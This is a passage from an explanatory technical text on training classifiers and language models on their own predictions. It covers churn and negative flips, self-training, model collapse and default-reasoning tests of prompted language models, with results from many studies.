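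Some of the changes in the last row made predictions worse, even though every added label was true. Real labels are sometimes wrong, and mistakes are more common among labels that contradict the classifier. Suppose a two-class classifier is right 90% of the time, annotators are right 98% of the time, and their errors are independent. Annotators then contradict a correct prediction on 1.8% of inputs and a wrong one on 9.8%, so about 16% of the contradictions are the annotators' mistakes.

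### Prediction churn and negative flips

Engineers who update models usually measure prediction churn and negative flips. Prediction churn is the share of inputs on which two trained versions of a model disagree. A negative flip is an input that the old version classified correctly and the new one gets wrong. In the last table, the "predictions changed" column gives churn relative to the reference model, and the "right to wrong" column gives negative flips.

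Researchers calculate the negative flip rate in two ways. Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, divide the number of negative flips by the number of test inputs. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, divide it by the number of inputs the old model got right. If the old model was right on 9,000 of 10,000 inputs and the new one gets 180 of those wrong, the rate is 1.8% by the first definition and 2.0% by the second.

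Ricci and colleagues also report a relative rate, which is the negative flip rate divided by the rate expected if the two models' errors were unrelated. If the old model's error rate is 10% and the new one's is 8%, the expected rate is 0.9 × 0.08 = 7.2%. An observed negative flip rate of 1.8% then gives a relative rate of 25%.

A model's accuracy can change little even when many of its answers switch between right and wrong. Zhang (2026), in *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers*, describes a model that answers questions about images and is trained to recognise when none of the offered answers is right. One training method lowered accuracy on 5,626 ordinary questions by only 0.37 percentage points, but the model got 62 questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly and corrected 41 wrong answers.

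Neither churn nor negative flips measure cautious monotonicity. Two released versions of a model usually differ in their data, and often in their design, so churn between them includes both changes that the new data justify and changes that they don't. The earlier classifier that predicts the more common label for everyone is cautiously monotonic, yet its churn was 100% when one unexpected default reversed its prediction for every applicant. Negative flips exclude changes from wrong to right, but cautious monotonicity applies to every conclusion, including false ones.

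| Measure | What differs between the two models | Which changes count | Needs true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-label insertion test | Added self-labels, and training noise | All, beyond those in the control | No |
| Prediction churn | Anything | All | No |
| Negative flip rate | Anything | Right to wrong only | Yes |

### How often retrained models disagree

Prastalo and Jablonka (2026), in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, measured churn between models trained on different samples of the same data. They used nine chemistry datasets with yes-or-no labels, such as whether a molecule blocks a certain enzyme. For each dataset, they set aside a fixed test set and drew ten bootstrap training sets from the remaining data. Each bootstrap set was the same size as the original and drawn with replacement, so some examples appeared several times and others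 not at all. They trained a small neural network on each set and compared all 45 pairs of networks.

Two networks disagreed on 8.0% to 21.8% of the test molecules, depending on the dataset, while their accuracy differed by only 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points on average. On datasets where one label was much rarer, predictions for the rarer class were two to four times as unstable. In one such dataset, where 78% of molecules could enter the brain, the networks disagreed on 18.0% of the molecules that couldn't and 5.2% of those that could.

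These figures are not forecasts for an operator who adds 500 new examples to a file, because the operator keeps all the old examples, while two bootstraps share only about 40% of them. Churn also depends on the test set. On one dataset it was 12.5%, 16.1% or 18.1%, depending on how Prastalo and Jablonka split the data.

Random initial weights explain little of this churn. When Prastalo and Jablonka averaged five networks trained on the same bootstrap from different starting weights, churn between two such averages changed by at most 0.6 points on eight of the nine datasets. The choice of training examples therefore seems to cause most of the disagreement.

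A single extra training run can identify many of the unstable predictions. Prastalo and Jablonka ranked test molecules by how often their predicted label changed between runs, then measured the share of all label changes that occurred in the top 30%. With one extra run, the top 30% contained 48% to 83% of the changes, depending on the dataset. With all ten runs, it contained 58% to 100%. Their introduction gives the second range for one extra run, but their detailed results give it for ten. The ten-run figure is an upper bound because the same runs supplied both the ranking and the changes. Ranking molecules by a single model's uncertainty worked less well on every dataset.

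An operator who already does the control runs of the insertion test gets this information without extra work. A loan officer could review the applicants whose predictions differ between seeds. But a prediction can be stable and still be wrong, as Prastalo and Jablonka point out.

### Remedies for churn and negative flips

One remedy is an ensemble, which averages the predictions of several models. Prastalo and Jablonka found that averaging five networks, each trained on its own bootstrap sample, reduced churn by 40% to 54% without reducing accuracy. Training takes five times as much computation, and every prediction requires running all five networks.

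They also propose a method that needs less compute, which trains two networks together on different bootstrap samples and penalises differences between their predictions. It reduced churn by a median of 65%, but accuracy fell by 0.7 points on average and by 7.1 points on one dataset. The right penalty strength depends on the type of network. A value that worked for the small networks reduced the accuracy of a pretrained image model by 26 points.

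An ensemble is usually more stable but does not guarantee cautious monotonicity. In the earlier example, a weighted vote among three rules changed its prediction for Bob after Ann's predicted repayment was added to the data.

Another remedy is distillation, which trains the new model to reproduce another model's outputs as well as the training labels. When the outputs come from the old model, they are the soft labels discussed earlier, and they pull the new model towards the old one. The new model may also copy the old one's mistakes. Ricci and colleagues describe a version by Yan and colleagues (2021) that gives more weight to examples the old model classified correctly.

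Ricci and colleagues studied updates that add new classes. Their old model distinguished 500 kinds of object in photographs from the ImageNet collection, and the new one had to distinguish 1,000. More classes leave less room for each one, so the new model can assign a photograph that the old one classified correctly to an added class.

Their method, margin preserving training, works on the scores a network gives each class before picking the highest. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the others. During training, they add a fixed bonus to the scores of the new classes. With a bonus of 1.5, a photograph of a cat (an old class) has to score more than 1.5 points higher for "cat" than for "dog" (a new class) before "cat" wins. After training they remove the bonus, and the old classes keep their wider margins. The bonus makes the new classes harder to recognise,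 so they also distil from two models, the old one and an ordinary new one trained on all 1,000 classes.

The table gives their results on ImageNet. The negative flip rate covers photographs from the 500 old classes.

| Method | Negative flip rate | Error on old classes | Error on all classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 9.15% | 28.40% | 32.88% |
| Distillation from the old model, matching probabilities | 8.09% | 27.73% | 32.69% |
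| Distillation from the old model, matching scores | 7.55% | 27.98% | 34.70% |
| Distillation from eight new models and the old one | 7.61% | 27.28% | 32.13% |
| Margin preserving, matching probabilities | 6.09% | 24.68% | 32.76% |
| Margin preserving, matching scores | 6.02% | 25.46% | 34.12% |

Matching scores instead of probabilities reduced negative flips slightly more, but raised the overall error by more than a point. Margin preserving training with probabilities has about the same overall error as ordinary training, but it benefits users of the old classes and harms users of the new ones. The two halves of the classes count equally in the overall error, so the error on the new classes must have risen from about 37.4% to 40.8%. The method also requires training one extra model, while distillation from an ensemble requires eight.

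*RAGFlip* (2026), a study of negative flips in search systems, mentions that Schumann and colleagues (2024) interpolated between the weights of the old and new models as another remedy.

An operator can also keep the old model and use its prediction for some inputs. Using it wherever the two models disagree would cancel the update, so the operator needs a way to guess which changes are for the worse. Sheng and Lu tried several signals on updates of open-weight language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The new model's confidence worked best for multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics. On harder mathematics and code, it more often helped to add a measure of how much the update had changed an answer's probability. No signal was best for every update, and one of the two programming tests had only 10 to 17 negative flips per update, which is few for judging a signal. Sheng and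 Lu describe their fallback as a proof of concept, and it requires keeping both models in service.

Zhang's method avoids this choice by leaving the original model unchanged. A small additional classifier decides when to replace the model's answer with "none of the above", and the operator limits how many correct answers it may lose on a separate set of labelled questions. With a limit of zero, the system lost no correct answers on the 5,626 ordinary questions and recognised 61.9% of the unanswerable ones, up from 54.6%. With a limit of 0.5%, it lost 8 correct answers and recognised 74.1%. Ordinary training on examples of unanswerable questions reached 87.5% but lost 140 correct answers. Zhang's method cannot correct a wrong answer to an ordinary question, whereas the ordinary training corrected 33.

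### When more data makes a classifier less accurate

Preventing lost conclusions doesn't ensure that a classifier becomes more accurate as its data grow. Suppose 60% of applicants repay, and a lender predicts the same outcome for everyone, whichever is more common in its records, or default if there is a tie. This classifier is cautiously monotonic.

- With one borrower on file, it predicts repayment with probability 0.6 and is then wrong about 40% of applicants. Otherwise, it predicts default and is wrong about 60%. Its average error is 48%.
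- With two borrowers, it predicts repayment only if both repaid, which has probability 0.36. Its average error rises to 52.8%.
- With three borrowers, its average error falls to 47.0%.

Here the increase comes only from how the classifier handles ties. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (Viering and Loog, 2021) reviews more serious cases. In "peaking", the error rises to a maximum and then falls. This can happen to a least-squares classifier when the number of examples is close to the number of input features. The classifier can then fit every example exactly, and label noise can produce very large weights. In "dipping", the error rises and never returns to its earlier minimum. This can happen when no available rule is exactly right and the learner minimises a loss that differs from the error rate. A linear classifier may then find the best boundary from a few examples and move to a worse one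 as more arrive, because the worse one has a smaller loss.

*LCDB 1.1* shows that such curves occur on real data. It covers 24 kinds of learner, each trained on sets of many sizes, with 25 repeats at each size. An increase in error counted only if it passed a statistical test that allowed for the number of sizes compared. On 72 carefully selected datasets, 11% of the curves had a significant increase in error, and 14% had either such an increase or another irregular shape.

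Greedy decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers both violate cautious monotonicity, yet only 1.5% of learning curves for decision trees and 3.8% for nearest neighbours were badly behaved, compared with 58.1% for one type of support vector machine. A learner can therefore lose conclusions when its own predictions are added to its training data and still improve fairly steadily on average.

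*Making Learners (More) Monotone* (Viering, Mey and Loog, 2019) proposes a way to prevent updates that increase the error. When a new batch of labelled examples arrives, the operator sets part of it aside for validation, trains a new model on the rest and all the earlier data, and compares it with the current model on the validation examples. The new model replaces the current one only if it is significantly better according to McNemar's test, which looks at the examples that exactly one of the two models gets right. The validation examples then join the training data for the next round.

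If the test has a probability of at most α of accepting a new model that is no better, then the probability that no update in n rounds increases the error is at least (1 − α)^n. For 40 rounds with α = 0.05, this lower bound is only 13%, but the method did much better in practice. On images of handwritten digits, 27% of ordinary retrainings increased the error, compared with less than 1% under this method. The average error over all rounds was about the same, 42% and 41%. A third method, which used the validation examples to choose the strength of a penalty on the weights, had a lower average error of 35%, but 45% of its updates increased the error.

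The method can also keep an outdated model. The validation sets for the digits contained 20 examples, so at α = 0.05 a new model passes the test only if it gets at least five more right than the current model, a drop in error of at least 25 percentage points. Smaller improvements never lead to an update unless the validation sets grow. Viering and Loog describe a later method that needs no validation data. They also report a proof that any learner can be modified so that its average error rate never rises. The proof extended the result of *A universally consistent learning rule with a universally monotone error* (2021), which refuted an older conjecture that no such learner could also approach the best possible error on every problem.

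The 2019 method also protects conclusions when every validation label agrees with the current model, either because the outcomes were as predicted or because the model supplied the labels itself. The current model then makes no errors on these examples, so no new model can beat it, and the operator keeps it along with all its predictions. The examples still join the training data, so any wrong self-labels can affect the model that eventually replaces it.

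## Training a classifier on its own predictions

If a classifier labels every input and is closed under self-training, training it on its own labels can neither harm nor improve it. People who use self-training usually have a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones, and they hope to improve the classifier by learning from the unlabelled ones. Only a learner that is not closed under self-training can improve this way, and it can also get worse.

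Chapelle, Schölkopf and Zien (2006), in *Semi-Supervised Learning*, trace self-training to papers from 1965 onwards and point out that its effect depends on the learning method it uses. They give the two cases proved earlier, that self-labels have no effect when the method minimises the number of errors but can move the boundary when it maximises the margin. They write that for other methods it seems unclear what self-training does or assumes.

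Training a classifier on its own predictions can improve it only if the distribution of the inputs carries information about the labels. Suppose the debt-to-income ratios of a lender's applicants form two clusters, one below 35% and one above 50%. A boundary between the clusters is a better guess than one that cuts through a cluster, even before the lender knows how any of these loans turned out. If the ratios are spread evenly, the unlabelled applicants don't help locate the boundary.

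### The standard procedure

Amini and colleagues describe the usual procedure:

1. Train a classifier on the labelled examples.
2. Predict a label for every input in an unlabelled pool.
3. Move the inputs with confident predictions from the pool to the training set, with their predicted labels.
4. Train again on the enlarged set, and repeat from step 2 until the pool is empty or no confident predictions remain.

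Choosing only confident predictions in step 3 does not break closure by itself, because adding any of a cautiously monotonic learner's own labels to its training data does not change its predictions. Closure fails when step 2 rounds a probability to a definite label, or when retraining in step 4 on labels the learner already predicted changes its predictions, as can happen with maximum-margin classifiers and networks trained with early stopping.

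The selection in step 3 affects how much the classifier changes. A maximum-margin classifier doesn't change when it is retrained with self-labeled points outside the empty strip around its boundary, so a threshold that accepts only those points prevents any learning. With hard labels and the cross-entropy loss, the size of the gradient on the stored class's score equals the total probability the model gave to the other classes, so the labels most likely to be right change the model the least. The gradient's size is 0.05 for a prediction with 95% confidence and 0.4 for one with 60%.

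According to *MTSSL* (2026), the usual confidence threshold for self-labels is 0.95, and a very high threshold leaves few of them to train on. *Rescuing Discarded Boundary Samples in Semi-Supervised Learning* (2026) reports that FixMatch uses a fixed threshold, FlexMatch uses a different one for each class, and FreeMatch adapts its threshold during training, while other methods keep uncertain labels but give them less weight. All of these methods rely on the model's confidence, and *CoVar* (2026) points out that a model can be as confident in its errors as in its correct predictions. Training on these errors reinforces them, which researchers call confirmation bias.

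FixMatch also trains the model to give an altered copy of an image the label it predicted for the original. The model may not yet predict that label for the copy, so cautious monotonicity would allow other predictions to change. The new information comes from the developer's assumption that the alteration doesn't change the class.

### When self-labels help

In 2020, Oymak and Gulcu proved that rejecting uncertain predictions can help a linear classifier trained on its own predictions when each class forms a Gaussian cloud. Suppose each class's centre is 1 unit from the best classifier's boundary, the noise has standard deviation 0.75, and the first classifier is 73 degrees off the best direction. By their formula, if there are as many unlabelled examples as features, one round of training on all the self-labels reduces this angle to 64 degrees. Rejecting inputs within 0.5 of the first classifier's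 boundary reduces it to 62. With unlimited unlabelled examples, both versions reach about 50 degrees, so rejection no longer helps.

In their simulations with 400 features and 20 labelled examples, three rounds with new unlabelled inputs each time gave a noticeably better classifier than twenty rounds on one fixed pool. On a fixed pool, the classifier can reach a point where retraining reproduces the labels it was trained on, so further rounds change nothing. The classifier is then closed on that pool but still performs poorly.

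*The Role of Pseudo-labels in Self-training Linear Classifiers* later found that the best kind of label depends on the number of rounds. With few rounds, confident and fairly hard labels work best because each round has to change the classifier a lot, while soft labels and small changes work better over many rounds. If one class is much rarer than the other, self-training falls well short of training on true labels. This gap nearly closes when the labels move gradually from soft to hard and the classifier's constant term, which shifts its boundary, stays at its initial value.

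On real data, the gain can disappear once we control for the extra training. *Label-Efficient Learning for Ground-Based Sky-Image Classification* (Bou Dagher, Bu-Dager and Zegarlinski, 2026) trained a classifier to sort photographs of the sky into seven types. It used a pretrained network with a new final part, accepted the classifier's own labels when its confidence was above 95%, and ran every experiment with five random seeds.

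| Images labelled by people | Accuracy without self-labels | Accuracy with self-labels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.5% | 64.6% |
| 299 | 69.9% | 69.4% |
| 1,000 | 71.5% | 71.8% |
| 3,999 | 73.0% | 73.3% |

The models trained on their own labels had trained for longer, so Bou Dagher and colleagues trained a control for the same number of extra steps on the original labelled images. Self-training did not consistently beat this control. Wrong labels are an unlikely explanation, since between 94.6% and 97.7% of the accepted labels were right. The accepted images came mostly from the easy types, such as clear sky, which the model already recognised.

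Self-training has worked much better for language models that write code. A language model can be seen as a classifier that gives a probability to every possible next token, or piece of text. In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues at Apple (2026) had models write one solution to each of about 10,000 programming problems, then trained each model on its own solutions without checking whether any were correct. One model, Qwen3-30B-Instruct, then solved 55.3% of the problems in a coding benchmark on the first try, up from 42.4%. Changing only how the original model sampled its answers raised its score to at most 43.5%. All six models they tried improved.

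This worked because Zhang and colleagues changed the probabilities before sampling by removing unlikely tokens. If they had sampled from the model's exact probabilities, the expected loss would already have been at its minimum, as with soft labels. If a model gives three tokens probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5%, and the sampling keeps only the top two, the model trains towards 84% and 16%. This removes mistakes at points where the syntax allows only one continuation, while keeping all the plausible approaches available where a problem has several.

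*Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) adds a step in which the model checks its own solutions before training on them. This also improved Qwen3 models, but the paper warns that a model that checks its own solutions can reinforce its systematic mistakes.

### Removing noise and forgetting the signal

Repeated self-training can do harm even when every round uses fresh inputs. *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts* (Wu, Yang and Sun, February 2026) analyzes its effect round by round for linear models with more features than examples. The first model trains on real but noisy outcomes. Each later model trains on a new batch of inputs, using only the previous model's exact outputs as labels. In each round, the procedure picks the model with the smallest weights among those that fit the batch perfectly.

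A batch with fewer examples than features cannot determine every part of the old model, and the new model loses the parts left undetermined. Those parts contain both noise from the original outcomes and signal, which predicts real outcomes. Wu and colleagues prove that the error is the sum of a term that shrinks as noise is lost and a term that grows as signal is lost.

For example, suppose there are twice as many features as examples and the noise variance is 4. One direction of the inputs has 25 times the variance of any other, and the true outcome depends only on that direction, with a weight of 1. Their formulas give these errors (rounded), compared with 25 for a model that always predicts zero:

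| Rounds of self-training | Error from lost signal | Error from noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 4.04 | 4.07 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 2.05 | 2.19 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 1.09 |
| 5 | 1.10 | 0.18 | 1.28 |
| 10 | 3.07 | 0.04 | 3.11 |

The best time to stop is after three rounds. Wu and colleagues give a way to estimate this stopping point from the original training data, without a separate validation set.

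In this example, the lost signal shrinks all the model's outputs in the same proportion, so a classifier that uses only the sign of the output would keep improving. A classifier can get worse when the answer depends on several directions of unequal strength, because the weaker ones fade first. If a second direction had only twice the normal variance, the model would keep 85% of the strong signal after three rounds but only 20% of the weak one. Wu and colleagues also tested ResNet-50, an image network, on the CIFAR-10 collection of small photographs. Its error fell and then rose at a moderate noise level, and kept falling for longer at a high one.

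Both the gain and the harm come from dropping the original data. If a batch has at least as many examples as features, the new model is identical to the old one. The models are also identical if the operator keeps the original examples and adds the new batch. The old model fits both sets, and it already had the smallest weights among all models that fit the original examples, so retraining produces it again.

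### Predictions that enter the data unnoticed

Self-labels can enter a training set by accident. Suppose a lender's classifier marks some applicants as "high risk", and the software saves the label in their customer records. Another team later builds a training set from those records and mistakes the label for a loan officer's judgement. The new classifier then trains on the old one's predictions as if they were independent evidence.

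Medical records can have the same problem. He, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, report that 31.5% of US hospitals were already using generative AI in clinical work. If an AI writes "no acute findings" in the report on an X-ray that shows a small collapsed lung, the report stays in the patient's record, and a later model trained on it may learn that such X-rays are normal.

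To see how far this could go, they trained a model to write reports on 9,781 chest X-rays. Each later model saw the same real X-rays but trained only on the reports written by the model before it. Every model started from the same pretrained weights, so the decline came from the reports and not from repeated training of one network. After four generations:

- The share of reports that gave false reassurance, by stating "no acute findings" when the X-ray showed a critical problem, had risen from 13.3% to 40.3%.
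- The number of different words in the reports had fallen from 8,186 to 94.
- The models did not invent more findings than before. They left real ones out.

Omissions are hard to notice in a training set, because a report that doesn't mention a collapsed lung has nearly the same effect on training as one that rules it out. He and colleagues also found that text models became more confident on generated text while getting much worse at predicting real clinical notes. A hospital that tested its model on recent, partly generated records could therefore believe the model was improving.

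This experiment is a worst case, because training used no human-written reports after the first generation. Real hospitals keep their old records, and doctors correct some of the new ones. Mixing in real data and filtering the generated data for quality both reduced the damage, but generating more data did not prevent it.

### Model collapse

Researchers call this kind of decline model collapse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) describes how, in models that generate text or images, common patterns become more frequent, rare ones disappear, and the outputs become more alike.

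Rare patterns disappear partly by chance. Suppose one in 1,000 documents mentions a certain disease, and a model reproduces this rate exactly. If the next model trains on 1,000 documents from the first, there is a 37% chance that none mentions the disease. The new model never writes about it, and neither does any model trained only on its output. Xie and Hu report that in a simple version of this loop without real data, the model eventually produces the same outcome every time.

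Collapse depends heavily on whether generated data replace the original data or are added to them. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves for Gaussian data that pure replacement forces a model away from the true distribution, and states that this changes if even 1% of the data are real. We can check this on a model that estimates only an average. Suppose real observations have a standard deviation of 10, and the first model averages 100 of them, so its typical error is 1. Each later model trains on the data listed in the table. The values generated in each round vary randomly around the previous model's average, with the same standard deviation as real observations.

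| Training data in each round | Typical error after 99 more rounds | Limit as rounds continue |
|---|---|---|
| 100 generated values, nothing else | 10 | none |
| 99 generated values and 1 new real one | 6.6 | 7.1 |
| All earlier data and 100 generated values | 1.28 | 1.28 |

In the first row, each round adds another random error of the same size. In the third, the values generated in round t make up only 1/(t + 1) of the data, so they add an error of 1/(t + 1). The squares of these errors, 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, sum to less than 1.65, and the square root of the sum approaches the limit of 1.28. Storing the average instead of random values drawn around it would leave the error at 1, because this model is closed under soft self-labels.

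Adding data instead of replacing them therefore limits the harm, but generated data are still not as good as real data. After 99 rounds, the model in the third row has trained on 10,000 values. If all of them were real, its typical error would be 0.1.

Whether this counts as collapse depends on the definition. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines it as an error significantly larger than the same amount of natural data would give, and by that standard the third row collapses. It does not collapse if the term means getting steadily worse until the model is useless. *Context Collapse* (2026) reports a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its data grow. For example, if 0.1% of the values come from a model whose average is off by 1, the new average stays off by 0.001 however many values we collect. The error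 that remains may be too small to matter.

Xie and Hu describe collapse as generally irreversible. But an operator who still has the original data can go back and train on them.

### Extending answers without withdrawing any

An operator can also use a classifier that is allowed to abstain. If the classifier satisfies cautious monotonicity but not cut, adding its own predictions to the training set lets it answer more inputs without withdrawing any earlier answer. The distance rule described earlier behaves this way.

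Suppose a lender automatically approves any applicant whose ratio is within 3 percentage points of that of a borrower recorded as having repaid, and refers everyone else to a loan officer. The only such borrower so far has a ratio of 30%, so the rule approves applicants from 27% to 33%. If the software records every approved applicant as having repaid, approving an applicant at 33% extends the range to 36%, approving one at 36% extends it to 39%, and so on.

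This works well if there is a gap between the groups. If the applicants who would repay all have ratios below 36%, and the rest have ratios of 45% or more, the chain stops at the gap and the rule correctly covers the whole group. In Oymak and Gulcu's analysis, a gap between the classes also lets self-training improve a linear classifier.

Without a gap, the chain continues into the wrong group. Suppose applicants above 38% default, and the chain reaches 60% in steps of 3 points. All eight labels from 39% to 60% are then wrong, and they all derive from one real observation. The error at 39% causes the other seven, and no later self-label can correct it, because the rule never withdraws an answer.

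Observed outcomes may not correct the rule either. If a borrower at 45% defaults, the rule still approves applicants at 45%, since it uses only recorded repayments. The lender could require a loan officer to review anyone within 3 points of an observed default. That would stop automatic approvals between 42% and 48%, but the rule would still approve an applicant at 55%, because the stored labels at 54% and 57% are enough to support that approval without the one at 45%.

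The standard self-training procedure resembles this rule, since it abstains below its confidence threshold. It also never revises a self-label, because accepted examples leave the unlabeled pool. Amini and colleagues describe the result as mistakes that snowball. If each new label is right 95% of the time when the label it relies on is right, and always wrong otherwise, a label ten steps from the last observation is right about 60% of the time. The confidence score doesn't reflect this, because the classifier is trained on the earlier labels as if they were observed.

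Relabelling the whole pool in every round allows wrong labels to change, but a classifier can still get stuck. This happened in simulations from 2020 in which classifiers relabelled a fixed pool every round.

### Choices for the person who maintains the dataset

The most useful precaution is to record where each label came from, because every other choice depends on it. For a self-label, the record should include the model version, the predicted probability and, where possible, the examples the prediction relied on. In the lender's chain, as soon as the borrower at 45% defaults, an analyst could use the record to delete that borrower's label and the five that followed from it. The analyst would still have to find the errors at 39% and 42%, but without the record the only safe option would be to check every label in the file.

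Inspecting the data afterwards is a poor substitute. Xie and Hu mention watermarks, which let others filter out a model's output, but these work only if the model's developer added them. They also describe an experiment on "subliminal learning" in which researchers gave a language model a preference for owls and had it generate data unrelated to owls. A second model trained on these data came to prefer owls too, even after the data were filtered. This happened only when both models came from the same original model, as they normally do in self-training.

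A maintainer could treat the labels as follows:

| Source of the label | In training | In testing |
|---|---|---|
| Observed outcome, or a person who had not seen the prediction | Full weight | Yes |
| A person who confirmed a prediction | Full weight, but with its own mark | Only with caution, since the prediction may have influenced the person |
| The classifier itself | As a probability with limited weight, or not at all | No |

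Storing a self-label as a probability keeps the classifier's uncertainty, and for some learners it guarantees that training on the label leaves the classifier unchanged. *A soft-labeled self-training approach* argues that these soft labels also give a lower expected loss than hard labels in many cases. Hard labels make sense when the operator wants the classifier to change and can check whether it improved.

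Hard labels can also mislead people who use the dataset for other purposes. *When to Trust Confidence Thresholding* (2026) derives the bias they introduce into later statistical estimates. Suppose 96% of one group of applicants repay and 3% of another do, and the classifier predicts these rates correctly. With hard labels, the dataset shows repayment rates of 100% and 0%, so an analyst would find a difference of 100 percentage points instead of 93.

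The weight of the self-labels matters most when there are many of them. If a learner averages the loss over a file with 1,000 observed outcomes and 100,000 self-labels, the observed outcomes get about 1% of the weight. Amini and colleagues' objective averages the loss separately for each kind of label and multiplies the self-labelled part by a chosen constant. With a constant of 0.1, the observed outcomes get about 91% of the weight, however many self-labels the operator adds.

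Retraining from the same base model in every round also helps. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) describes a pipeline that generates new questions, has a strong verified labeller answer them, and adds them to all the earlier verified data. It then trains the original base model on the combined data instead of continuing from the latest version, so a fault in one version's weights does not pass directly to the next. An operator who uses self-labels could do the same, recomputing the labels each round.

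Finally, the operator needs a human-labelled test set that is never used for training. The insertion test can detect that self-labels changed the classifier's predictions, but the operator needs true labels to tell whether the changes were improvements. The test set should include inputs on which the classifier was unsure, because confident predictions are mostly about easy cases. It should also contain enough examples of each rare class to measure it separately, since rare classes are the first to disappear from the classifier's predictions. To credit an improvement to the self-labels, the operator has to compare the new classifier with one trained for the same number of steps without them, as Bou Dagher and colleagues did.

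## Language models that add their own conclusions to the prompt

An operator can use a language model to classify inputs without retraining it, by writing labelled examples or facts into the prompt (the text the model receives) and asking for the label of a new input. Researchers call this in-context learning. The model's weights don't change, so it uses the examples only while they remain in the prompt. The prompt therefore plays the role of the training set D, and adding a line to it replaces retraining.

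In a chat, every answer the model gives becomes part of the prompt for the next question. Suppose a lender types in the two borrowers from its file and asks about applicants at 35% and 45% in the same conversation. By the second question, the model's label for the first applicant is already in the prompt. If the model gives each applicant the label of the nearest example, its predictions will depend on the order of the questions, as the lender's nearest-neighbour classifier's did. Chat software marks which text the model wrote, so the model could discount its own labels, but nothing ensures that it does.

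### A test with three prompts

Cautious monotonicity requires that stating one of the model's conclusions in the prompt does not reverse another. We can test this with three prompts, each in a new conversation. The example below comes from *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Kirkpatrick and Sterken, 2025). All three prompts contain the same rules, each of which has exceptions: adults are employed, college students are not employed, and college students are adults.

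| Prompt | Facts about Sam | Question | Answer the rules support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sam is a college student | Is Sam an adult? | yes |
| 2 | Sam is a college student | Is Sam employed? | no |
| 3 | Sam is a college student and an adult | Is Sam employed? | no |

A model that gives the supported answers to prompts 1 and 2 has concluded that Sam is an adult and that he is not employed. If it then answers "yes" or "unknown" to prompt 3, adding the first conclusion to the prompt has made it drop the second. If it gets prompt 1 or 2 wrong, the example doesn't test whether it keeps the expected conclusions, so a score should include only cases where the model draws both.

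A language model can answer "unknown", so cautious monotonicity and cut are separate requirements for it, as they are for any classifier that can abstain. A model that answers "yes" to prompt 1, "unknown" to prompt 2 and "no" to prompt 3 violates cut, because it reached a new conclusion only after its own conclusion was added to the prompt.

Two controls make the result easier to interpret. Most chat software samples answers at random, so the operator should ask each question many times or read the answer probabilities directly. The operator should also try a version of prompt 3 that repeats "Sam is a college student" instead of adding that he is an adult. If this changes the answer too, the model is reacting to the extra sentence and not to its content.

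### Why a restated conclusion can change the answer

In *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence*, Alpay and Alakkad (2026) prove that inference from a prompt is cautiously monotonic under certain conditions. They use the prompt's literal content to rule out some situations and its implied meaning to rank the rest by how well they match what the writer seems to intend. A conclusion follows from the prompt if it holds in all the best-ranked situations.

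If the ranking stays fixed, this is a ranked preferential model. Alpay and Alakkad's theorem assumes that adding a conclusion leaves the best-ranked situations unchanged, and the earlier proof for preferential models shows that a fixed ranking guarantees this.

A real prompt can change the ranking. Suppose only two situations matter in the Sam example, and the model initially ranks the one in which he is not employed above the one in which he is. Sam is an adult in both, so adding that fact to the prompt rules out neither. But a reader may infer from its mention that the rule about adults is the important one here. If the model makes the same inference, it may reverse the ranking and conclude that Sam is employed.

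Alpay and Alakkad allow for this by giving later text priority over earlier text in the ranking. They prove that adding text preserves every earlier conclusion exactly when everything true in all the situations ranked best before the addition is also true in all those ranked best after it. The theorem concerns an idealised description of a model's behaviour, and they do not claim that a trained model contains such a ranking.

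There is evidence that a prompt's wording and order affect models even when its literal content stays the same. Kirkpatrick and Sterken found that swapping the order of two premises often changed a model's accuracy, and one version of GPT-4 Turbo fell below chance on one pattern after the swap. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, treated models' probabilities as betting odds and looked for sets of bets that would make a profit whatever the truth was. For example, if a model gives a claim a probability of 60% and its negation 70%, someone can bet against both and win 0.15 per unit staked. Dragonevskiy found guaranteed profits of up to this size in models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, from negations and from asking the same question in different formats.

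### What benchmarks have measured

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have tested the postulates directly on a language model. The closest studies measure whether models draw the right default conclusions and whether they withdraw them when they should.

Kirkpatrick and Sterken tested 28 models from 2024 or earlier on 20 patterns of default reasoning. The Sam example illustrates a pattern they call the weakened penguin principle, an instance of cautious monotonicity. They posed it as a single question, equivalent to prompt 3, so a wrong answer could mean that the model lost the conclusion or never drew it. Their overall scores cover only the 15 uncontroversial patterns, which do not include this one.

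Two of those 15 patterns resemble rational monotonicity. In one, a model should still conclude that Tweety the bird flies after learning that Tweety is a sparrow. In the other, it should infer from "birds fly" that white birds fly, as with the green birds discussed earlier. The best models did well on the sparrow pattern.

The answers that the benchmark counts as correct do not all follow from one logic. For example, given that dogs are hairy and have four legs, and that Fido is a three-legged dog, Kirkpatrick and Sterken count "Fido is hairy" as the right conclusion. This does not follow under Lehmann and Magidor's rational closure, for the same reason that "penguins have wings" does not. A high score therefore shows that a model agrees with expert judgement about examples, not that it satisfies a set of postulates.

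Two Claude models from Anthropic scored highest, at 96.5% and 96.0%. But "yes" is the accepted answer for 12 of the 15 patterns, so a program that always answered "yes" would score about 80%. Several models scored near 80%, which is weak evidence of reasoning. Kirkpatrick and Sterken also suspected that some models answered "yes" by default, because those models accepted the same conclusions when asked whether the conclusions followed deductively, and none of them do.

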